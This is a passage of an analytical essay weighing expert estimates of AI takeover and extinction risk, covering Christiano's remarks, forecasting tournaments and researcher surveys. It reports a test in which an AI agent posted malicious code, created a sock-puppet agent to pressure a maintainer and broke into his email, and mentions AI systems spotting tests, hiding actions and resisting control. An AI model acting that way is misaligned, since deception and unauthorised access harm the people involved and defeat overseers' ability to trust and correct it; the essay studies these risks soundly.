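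Wells quotes the lecture accurately, but his subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", doesn't follow from Christiano's remark about causes of death. An AI accident can be the most likely cause of someone's death even if that person will probably die of something else. To use invented numbers, a member of the audience might have a 30 per cent chance of dying in an AI accident, 25 per cent of dying from cancer, 20 per cent from heart disease and 25 per cent from everything else. The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, is closer to Christiano's words, but he was talking about most of the people in a Toronto theatre, and the claim may not hold for every reader, such as one who is 90 years old.

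EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) has one of the most accurate headlines, which continues "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps". The article makes clear that the 50 per cent is conditional and separates it from the one-year figure, although it has the lectures ending on 13 November, two days later than in the organiser's programme, AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). The headline's condition is still milder than Christiano's. He was talking about building AI as quickly and easily as possible, whereas a company could fail to take proactive steps just by carrying on as it does now.

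### Why a conditional figure is not a forecast

Suppose a doctor tells a smoker that he has an even chance of dying early if he keeps smoking. She hopes he will quit, and her overall estimate of his chance of dying early also depends on how likely she thinks that is.

The same applies to a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 50 per cent if the laboratories do nothing and 10 per cent if they act, and that there is a 60 per cent chance that they act. The overall risk is then

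0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 20% + 6% = 26%.

Someone who reports this as "a 50 per cent chance of takeover" assumes that the laboratories will certainly do nothing. If the chance that they act is 90 per cent, the overall risk falls to 14 per cent, although both conditional figures stay the same. Two people who agree entirely about the technology can therefore make very different forecasts if they disagree about how likely the laboratories are to act.

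This also means that Christiano's 15 per cent in September doesn't contradict his coin flip in November. The two figures would be consistent if, for example, he put the risk with precautions at 10 per cent and the chance of an all-out race at one in eight. He may instead have changed his mind between them. A conditional figure is also harder to check. If developers slow down and no takeover has happened by November 2029, that won't be evidence against the coin flip, because its condition won't have been met.

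### Why takeover is not extinction

Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if the survivors could not keep the environment habitable. But his definition doesn't require deaths, and he says a takeover would end human self-determination "even if we don't die".

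To turn Christiano's takeover estimates into an extinction estimate, we would have to multiply them by the probability that a takeover kills everyone, which he doesn't give in these statements. If it were 30 per cent, a number invented here for illustration, a 15 per cent risk of takeover would give a 4.5 per cent risk of extinction through takeover.

Experts can appear to agree when they are making different claims. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, writes that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. A newspaper could report that Irving and Christiano both say 50 per cent. But Irving is estimating extinction, which makes his claim far more pessimistic about the number of deaths, and his estimate does not have Christiano's three-year limit or condition about racing.

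### Christiano's reasons

Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI will automate AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might have systems capable of this within 18 months, and he thinks it could take from several months to several years. Better systems would then do better research and produce still better systems. He calls the evidence very uncertain, but thinks this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

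Another reason is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which Christiano argues could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports an example he gave in Toronto. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that an agent may deceive people to finish a task, but weaker evidence that one would try to keep power afterwards.

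Tests may not give enough warning either. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's point that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Christiano also thinks that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and make it unclear to the public who was causing the trouble, so that a government would struggle to intervene.

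Finally, Christiano doubts that developers could slow down in time, because competition pushes each of them to continue and their security is poor. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company stopped for safety reasons, an adversary might steal its methods and continue the work. He wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models now, until they have the means to slow down later.

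These reasons make a takeover more than a bare possibility, and other people can examine each of them. But they don't imply any particular percentage, as Christiano admits in a footnote.

### The other questions

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) argues explicitly from expert opinion, saying that Christiano's words "carry considerable weight" because he is one of the world's most respected and qualified AI safety researchers. By the usual signs of expertise, this is right. His part in RLHF alone is a technical achievement that people outside the safety field recognise.

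The field question is also easier to answer for Christiano than for Hinton, because a takeover is one of the failures that alignment research is meant to prevent. His time at the Safety Institute gave him some experience of government. He has less claim to expertise on espionage or on relations between the United States and China, both of which affect his argument for a pause.

On trustworthiness, Wilkins complains that someone who believed these warnings would be ripping the wires out of the walls, not sitting on OpenAI's board. Christiano's answer is that he joined because he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk. He may be wrong, but the choice is no sign of insincerity. He also wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, so being on the board has not kept him from criticising the company. Readers should still know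 about the seat. Field's article, published two months after he joined, describes him only as formerly of OpenAI, while Patel and Constantin both mention the seat and add that he was speaking as a private citizen.

Christiano's estimates concern takeover, but researchers already disagree about developments that would come well before it. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives around a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Christiano admits that few people share his view on pausing.

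### Specialists who chose the danger

A general objection to relying on alignment researchers is that people who think AI could escape human control are much more likely to enter the field than people who find the idea silly, so it isn't surprising that alignment researchers are worried. Those who stop worrying may also leave. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes one such case. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. After he left, the remaining specialists were a little more pessimistic on average, although nobody had discovered anything new about the danger.

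The usual reply is that people in most safety fields select themselves in this way. People who study avalanches or reactor accidents generally thought these dangers important before they began, and we still consult them. If we ignored everyone who chose to study a danger, we would be left with people who know less about it. Sceptics also select themselves, since a researcher who thinks AI is harmless will be happier to spend a career making it more powerful.

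The reply is right that self-selection is no reason to ignore specialists. But self-selection matters more for Christiano's percentages than for his account of how training can go wrong, because alignment researchers can check their claims about today's models but not a probability of takeover. An avalanche researcher who exaggerates the danger, by contrast, will be publicly wrong every winter.

It also matters less for changes of opinion than for the opinions themselves. Christiano's choice of career may explain why he worries about AI, but it doesn't explain why he became more worried in 2026. Specialists can also become less worried. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his extinction estimate from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

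A change of opinion can still reflect what someone already believed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano's picture is, apart from the timing, remarkably close to one he might have given in 2016. That could mean that Christiano understood the problem early, or that he now interprets new events to fit his earlier beliefs. A listener can learn more from the events that changed his mind, such as the speed of recent mathematical results and the behaviour of agents in tests, because people who never expected a takeover can examine those too.

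## Forecasting panels and whether expert judgement predicts anything

Hinton and Christiano both put numbers on the danger from AI, and both said that the numbers were matters of personal judgement. How much weight such a number deserves depends partly on how often expert judgement turns out to be right. Moti Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, gives a discouraging answer. Mizrahi, a philosopher, argues as follows:

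- An argument from expert opinion is weak unless the expert's word makes the claim significantly more likely to be true.
- Research on expertise shows that it does not.
- So arguments from expert opinion are weak.

He uses "weak" to mean that the premises, even if true, give the conclusion little or no support. This is much harsher than calling the argument defeasible, because a weak argument never properly supported its conclusion.

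Mizrahi's main evidence is a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published in 2005, of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists. Most of these experts did little better than chance. Mizrahi also cites findings that tax returns from professional preparers are more likely to contain errors than other people's, and that senior doctors were no better than interns at predicting what care elderly patients would want at the end of their lives, despite having spent much more time with the patients. He compares trusting experts to trusting a watch that gets the time right 55 per cent of the time.

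He also thinks that step-by-step procedures usually beat experts. When emergency staff at Cook County Hospital relied on their own judgement, they correctly diagnosed 75 per cent of the patients who were having heart attacks. They diagnosed 95 per cent when they followed a decision procedure.

The hospital example supports using procedures, but it does not show that experts are guessing. Doctors who recognise three heart attacks in four are doing something most passers-by could not, and somebody with medical knowledge had to design the procedure. The watch example is misleading too. A twelve-hour dial can show 720 different times to the minute, so a random guess would be right once in 720 tries. A watch that was right 55 per cent of the time would be a bad watch, but far better than guessing. A score of 55 per cent is close to chance only when a question has two equally likely answers. Mizrahi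 (2019) also assumes two equally likely answers in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, where he argues that experts who do no better than novices must do no better than chance, because novices guess and guessers are right half the time.

### Walton's reply and later answers

Walton replied that Mizrahi had reduced the scheme to a single premise, that an expert says so, and refused to consider the others. In Walton's view, each satisfactory answer to a critical question strengthens the argument, so nobody can settle its strength in advance for all experts.

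Mizrahi had already argued that a listener who asks whether an expert has evidence, or whether other experts agree, does not accept the claim just because an expert said so. If the expert has evidence, the listener accepts the claim partly because of it. If the expert has none, that is a better reason to reject the claim than the expert's word is to accept it. The same reasoning applies to the consistency question, with agreement among experts in place of evidence.

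Makuła (2022), in *The Devil is in the Framework*, concludes that the dispute between Mizrahi and Walton is about words. Mizrahi's definition covers only opinions that are unsupported by evidence and that other experts neither accept nor reject. Walton would also call arguments from such opinions weak, so Mizrahi's thesis amounts to a tautology.

Makuła is right about the definition but too lenient with Walton. Many of Tetlock's forecasters presumably had good credentials, stayed within their fields and had evidence to cite, yet their predictions were still poor. Makuła assumes that a claim is very likely to be true if the expert passes all six questions. Only a track record can show whether it is, and that record will differ from field to field, as Lumer said of his percentage *w*.

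The philosopher Markus Seidel argued instead that experts are by definition more accurate than chance. Mizrahi (2016), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, objected that no investigation could then test whether experts are accurate, because anyone whose opinions kept proving wrong would not count as an expert.

Martin Hinton (not the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton) gave a more useful answer in *Mizrahi and Seidel* (2015). He accepts the evidence that expert predictions are unreliable, but denies that this extends to expert opinion in general. A geologist can be excellent at identifying rocks but hopeless at predicting earthquakes. This limits Mizrahi's conclusion a good deal, but it does little to help anyone who cites experts on AI risk, since most of what they cite is prediction.

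### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Mizrahi's first premise can mean two things. An expert's word might make a claim significantly more likely than it was before, or it might make the claim more likely than not. Mizrahi usually seems to want the latter, but for rare events the difference is very large. The Bayesian version of the argument keeps the two apart:

posterior (updated) odds = prior (initial) odds × likelihood ratio

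Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century. (This figure is only an example, though it is also the median answer in a well-known survey of AI researchers.) The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An expert then says that the catastrophe will happen, and the listener believes the expert is twice as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. The odds double to 2 to 19, which is a probability of about 9.5 per cent.

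The expert's testimony has nearly doubled the probability of the claim, but the claim is still probably false. If a strong argument has to make its conclusion more likely than not, this one is weak. But a town that learned its flood risk had nearly doubled would want to look at its defences. Few sources could make such an unlikely claim more likely than not. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, has a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises the listener's probability only from 5 to 50 per cent. A source that is right 55 per cent of the time has a ratio of about 1.2, which raises it from 5 to 6 per cent. Mizrahi is right that such a small increase is hardly worth having.

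Forensic scientists use the same formula. According to *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”*, an expert witness should estimate only the likelihood ratio, because the prior odds depend on information from outside the expert's field. AI researchers who give a probability of catastrophe instead combine technical evidence with a starting opinion about how often new technologies end in disaster, and listeners cannot tell how much each contributed. Suppose two researchers both assign the evidence a likelihood ratio of 5. If one starts at 1 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, they will end at about 5 and 56 per cent. They would seem to disagree about the evidence on AI, although only their starting opinions differ.

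### The critical questions as a network

Listeners still need a way to estimate a likelihood ratio. In *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022), Pei and Chin propose deriving it from Walton's questions. They argue that existing work on the scheme pays too little attention to research on when experts perform well. They revise the questions to reflect that research and make them parts of a Bayesian network. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* had already presented a model of this kind, based on expertise and trustworthiness.

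Each node in such a network represents something that may or may not be true, and a table gives its probability for every state of the nodes that influence it. The documentation for a software version, *argument Bayesian Network*, lists ten nodes, including the hypothesis, the expert's assertion of it, whether the expert has genuine expertise, and the expert's practice, feedback, evidence and way of reaching a decision.

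A much smaller network shows how this works. Suppose a genuine expert would assert a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, while a pretender would assert it with probability 0.5 in either case. A listener who thinks the speaker is equally likely to be either should expect the assertion with probability 0.65 if the claim is true and 0.35 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If good answers to the critical questions raise the probability that the speaker is genuine to 90 per cent, the ratio rises to about 3.3. The assertion then raises the probability of a claim that started at 5 per cent to 15 per cent instead of 9. Each answer makes the argument somewhat stronger or weaker, which is closer to how sensible people treat experts than the approach in Carneades, where a critical question either defeats an argument or leaves it standing.

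The drawback is that somebody has to fill in the tables, and although doctors have plenty of past diagnoses to count, people who predict human extinction have no comparable record. The research that Pei and Chin want to include suggests that the likelihood ratio for these forecasters may be close to 1. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* gives three conditions for true expertise: a regular environment where certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, fast and accurate feedback, and enough structured practice. Weather forecasters meet all three, but nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do next year are more promising, because the forecasters soon find out whether they were right and can try again.

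### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields related to existential risk, and the others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts who are not usually specialists in the subject.

Participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases up to 2100, and answered dozens of questions about the nearer future. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. The answers to the long-range questions will not be known for decades, so the organisers could not simply pay whoever turned out to be right. They experimented with bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' answers.

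The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. The superforecasters' figure for extinction caused by AI was 0.38 per cent.

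The experts differed from the superforecasters in more than knowledge, so knowing more may not be why they were more worried. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and one commenter on the announcement suggests that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. They may have been pessimistic in general, or they may have shared doubts about whether governments can cope with emergencies.

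The superforecasters also have weaknesses. Their records cover questions that resolve within about two years, and Tetlock himself doubted that much longer forecasts would be useful. The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower risk estimates, but that is a different skill from predicting events. Another commenter points out that some forecasters with outstanding recent records, such as the group Samotsvety, think AI is more dangerous than the average superforecaster does, though this is a small and informal sample.

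The wording of a question about a very small probability can also change the answer enormously. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, which is plausible, but offered this as a personal opinion. Even a much smaller effect would matter when the disagreement is between estimates like 6% and 1%.

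Few participants changed their minds, despite the money on offer. Some later blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time the details had faded. But the most important reason may be that the two sides did not differ over the evidence available in 2022. The institute found that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, though they disagreed about what those developments would lead to.

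### Checking the near-term forecasts

Thirty-eight of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts against the outcomes. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and both did substantially better than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

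This result counts against the strong form of Mizrahi's second premise. By his own reasoning, novices are guessing, so people who clearly outperform them are doing better than chance. But the result also partly supports him, because the superforecasters matched the specialists without being specialists, which suggests that practice at forecasting helped about as much as knowledge of the subject.

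The tie does not help anyone choose between the two groups' extinction estimates, because a forecaster could exaggerate small risks sixfold and still have an excellent record. Forecasters are often graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If a certain kind of disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, someone who says 6 per cent will do worse than someone who says 1 per cent by an average of only 0.05², or 0.0025, per question. If an ordinary event happens after one forecaster gave it 60 per cent and another gave it 70 per cent, their scores are 0.16 and 0.09. That difference of 0.07 is as large as the average difference from 28 disaster questions combined.

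The error the two groups shared is more informative than their tie. The first step in Hinton's extinction scenario is that AI becomes far more capable than people. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in that direction, so anyone who relied on their 2022 risk estimates has a reason to revise them upwards. The size of the revision should depend on the later steps, which the resolved questions did not test, and on whether fast progress is dangerous in itself or only brings the same danger forward.

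### The 2026 expert panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what the experts said about an AI-related catastrophe that, within a five-year period, kills more than 10 per cent of the people alive. Today that would be more than 800 million people.

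They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are not extinction estimates, since most of humanity could survive such a catastrophe. They are also conditional, like Christiano's coin flip, so "experts say 10 per cent" is inaccurate. Someone who gave each scenario an even chance, and ignored everything in between, would estimate 6 per cent by 2100, or 3.6 per cent if they gave the rapid scenario one chance in five.

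The median expert is much less alarmed about the next few years than Christiano, who gave a 15 per cent chance of losing control within three years. Part of the difference is that a takeover need not kill anyone. Even so, the median expert gave 1 per cent by 2030 in a world of rapid progress, so most of the panel would probably find his timetable too short.

The experts' reasons are clearer than their numbers. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and societies have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into action. LeCun offers reassurance because he expects people to have time to correct faults as AI improves, but the panel's estimates suggest that the danger depends heavily on how much time they get.

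Some of the panel's other forecasts are easier to check. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The superforecasters' figure was slightly higher than the experts', so they don't give low probabilities to every alarming outcome. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if the event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031.

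Even a question that resolves soon may not settle what people want to know. The experts and superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Readers therefore need to ask the opinion question of a forecast, as they would of a quotation.

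### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these extinction probabilities, because none has a sound justification. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from crashes among similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of judgements that those people could reasonably reject. They also think a good forecasting record is not enough, because success with ordinary questions does not show that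 someone is accurate about very unlikely events.

Most of this is correct. The Brier score example supports their point about records, and the effect of asking for odds shows how unstable estimates of small probabilities can be. Their argument, like Gold's objection to Hubinger's figure, also applies to low estimates, including the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

The best reply is that governments cannot avoid making a judgement. A government that does nothing about a danger because nobody can calculate it is acting as though the danger were small, with no better basis than the forecasters have for their numbers. Forecasts can also be useful when their absolute level is wrong. The panel could be badly wrong about both 2 and 10 per cent and still be right that rapid progress is several times more dangerous than slow progress. That comparison is a judgement too, but it comes with reasons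 that people can examine and dispute, so it partly answers the objection about reasonable disagreement.

This reply shows that expert forecasts can help governments decide what to watch and which precautions to study first, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a particular percentage cannot justify an expensive restriction. They recommend precautions that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and many people who give high estimates of the risk would support these precautions too.

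Short-range accuracy is still relevant to forecasts of an event that has never happened. It can show whether a forecaster understands how fast AI is improving, is honest about uncertainty and changes their mind when they are wrong. Short-range forecasts can also test the early steps of an argument for extinction, such as whether AI agents get better at evading controls, because those steps can be observed before any extinction. But they cannot test the last step, or show which of two small probabilities is right. As with Hinton's estimate, humanity's survival would be very weak evidence for one probability over the other. For survival to favour a 1 per cent estimate over a 6 per cent one by 20 to 1, about 58 separate worlds like ours would all have to survive to 2100.

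## Surveys of AI researchers and the question of agreement

The consistency question did not settle the dispute between Hinton and LeCun, because each side could name eminent supporters. The obvious next step is to ask the whole profession, and several groups have surveyed AI researchers since 2023. Both sides of the debate cite the results. Some people say that AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent, to show that experts are alarmed, while others say that only 3 per cent of researchers worry about it, to show that they are not. Both figures come from surveys of thousands of people, but both summaries leave out part of the question.

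### Four surveys

The 5 per cent comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 of them took part. AI Impacts paid participants, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they replied.

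The 3 per cent figure comes from a University College London (UCL) survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited a random selection of authors who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, a broader group that includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Participants were unpaid and answered one question in their own words. The researchers sorted 3,718 replies into about 50 categories.

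A much smaller survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked researchers what they believe and also tested what they know about AI safety. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, polled attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

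| Survey | Date | Response | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 people, 15% of those invited | Probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 7.6% of 99,516 started; 4,260 responses analysed | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
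| Field | Published January 2025 | 111 people, about 10% of those invited | Agreement with nine statements and familiarity with eight concepts | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% said such risks are overstated |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | Median 25% |

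The AI Impacts figure is now three years old. The group ran its survey again in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked a forum for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". They had apparently not appeared by late 2026.

Opinion may have changed since 2023. That year, 35 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts asked said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 per cent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but anyone who cites the 5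 per cent as current expert opinion should at least give its date.

### Why 5 per cent and 3 per cent do not conflict

AI Impacts asked how likely something is, while the London team asked what worries people most. A cyclist might think she has a 5 per cent chance of dying on the road some day but worry more about someone stealing her bicycle, because theft is far more likely, it could happen this week, and a better lock would help prevent it. Similarly, a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and worry more about people misusing AI. The most common answers in London were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent).

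AI Impacts found the same pattern within the survey that produced the 5 per cent median. It asked some participants how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked about halfway down the list.

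Even the safety leaders treat how likely a risk is and how much to spend on it as separate questions. Their median estimate was five times that of the AI researchers, yet on average they leaned slightly towards spending less of their community's resources on AI takeover. About three quarters wanted to spend more on the danger of *people* using AI to seize power, presumably because they thought it more neglected.

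UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not", but the survey doesn't support this. It asked researchers for only one worry, so it can't distinguish someone whose second-greatest worry is extinction from someone who finds the idea absurd. The result therefore can't show that researchers think extinction unlikely.

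The 3 per cent figure also depends on the team's decision to count "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk. The three categories together cover at most 8.4 per cent of replies, since one reply could belong to several. That is still a small minority, though about as large as the group who named misinformation. Combining categories can raise the totals for other worries too. The team points out that nearly a quarter of the replies mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

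People who quote the 5 per cent figure often make a similar mistake. Many headlines in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, concedes that literal extinction may have made up only a small part of participants' estimates. The survey therefore doesn't support the claim that researchers give extinction a 5 per cent chance.

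The 5 per cent doesn't reflect general pessimism either. Sixty-eight per cent of the AI Impacts participants thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least 5 per cent to extremely bad outcomes. In London, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. An expert who says AI will probably be very good for the world doesn't contradict one who says it has a 5 per cent chance of ending the world.

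### When two estimates are inconsistent

Two probability estimates conflict directly only if they are about the same event, over the same period and under the same conditions. If one expert gives AI a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100 and another gives it 50 per cent, they disagree, and a listener cannot adopt both figures. Both experts may still be reasonable, because they may have different evidence.

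Estimates of different events are consistent if one person could hold them all without breaking the rules of probability. If one event can't happen without a second also happening, the first can't be more probable than the second. Someone can consistently give extinction 3 per cent and "extinction or permanent disempowerment" 20 per cent, but not the other way round. For the same reason, extinction within a hundred years can't be more likely than extinction at any time.

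The AI researchers did not quite pass this test as a group. AI Impacts randomly gave each of them one of three versions of its question. The first was about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, the second added "within the next 100 years", and the third was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcomes. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause these outcomes, since people could also use it to kill one another. Answers to the third version should therefore have been no higher than answers to the first, but the median was 10 per cent for the third and 5 per cent for the first.

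No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. The difference between the groups is also smaller than it looks from the medians. Of those who answered the general question, 47 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, compared with 51 per cent of those who answered the question about control. People usually reply in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half of a group choose 10 or more. A gap of four percentage points between groups of this size could be chance. Mentioning a specific cause could also have made the disaster easier to imagine, which would be a reason not to treat either median as precise.

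The same survey had a far larger inconsistency about dates. In the combined forecasts, machines had an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together, not about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much, but suggest it may have mattered that participants asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

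The format of the first question also affected the answers. Participants asked when machines would have an even chance of reaching human level gave an average of 17 years, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied 34. So an advocate could truthfully say that AI researchers expect human-level machines in about 17, 34 or 93 years, depending on the question.

The gap between the researchers' 5 per cent and the safety leaders' 25 per cent is harder to interpret. The leaders estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so one person could consistently hold both estimates. But that person would have to think causes other than AI add about 20 percentage points by 2100, which few people at a meeting largely about AI are likely to believe. The leaders also interpreted the question differently from one another.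 One put extinction itself below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

The choice of sample probably explains most of the gap. The organisers warn that most of their guests had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work. A public event at Harvard is a more extreme example. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the event's organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are not typical of the public, just as guests at a safety summit are not typical of AI researchers.

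### What the median hides

The median answer to the general question was 5 per cent, but researchers did not agree on that figure. The mean was 16.2 per cent. The lower half of the participants gave 5 per cent or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean, and the upper half must have given more than 27 per cent on average. It is therefore accurate to say both that the typical AI researcher sees a small risk and that many AI researchers see a very large one.

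Because the answers vary so widely, the survey is stronger evidence against extreme claims than for any claim in the middle. LeCun's view that there is nothing to worry about is inconsistent with what most of these researchers said, since 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. A prediction that AI will probably kill everyone is also well outside the usual range. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is higher than the median but not unusual. Anyone who quotes one of these three views still needs evidence for it, because many respondents had no more evidence about extinction than Hinton or LeCun does.

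### Whether the people who worry less know less

The consistency question is about what other *experts* assert, so it matters whether survey participants know the arguments they are judging. Field asked participants to rate their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the technical name for Hinton's argument that AI systems with almost any goal will pursue the same subgoals.

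Sixty-three per cent of the participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33 per cent for the alignment problem. The paper's abstract overstates this unfamiliarity by reporting that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21 per cent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, and others knew a little about it or had heard the name.

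The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with these concepts. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

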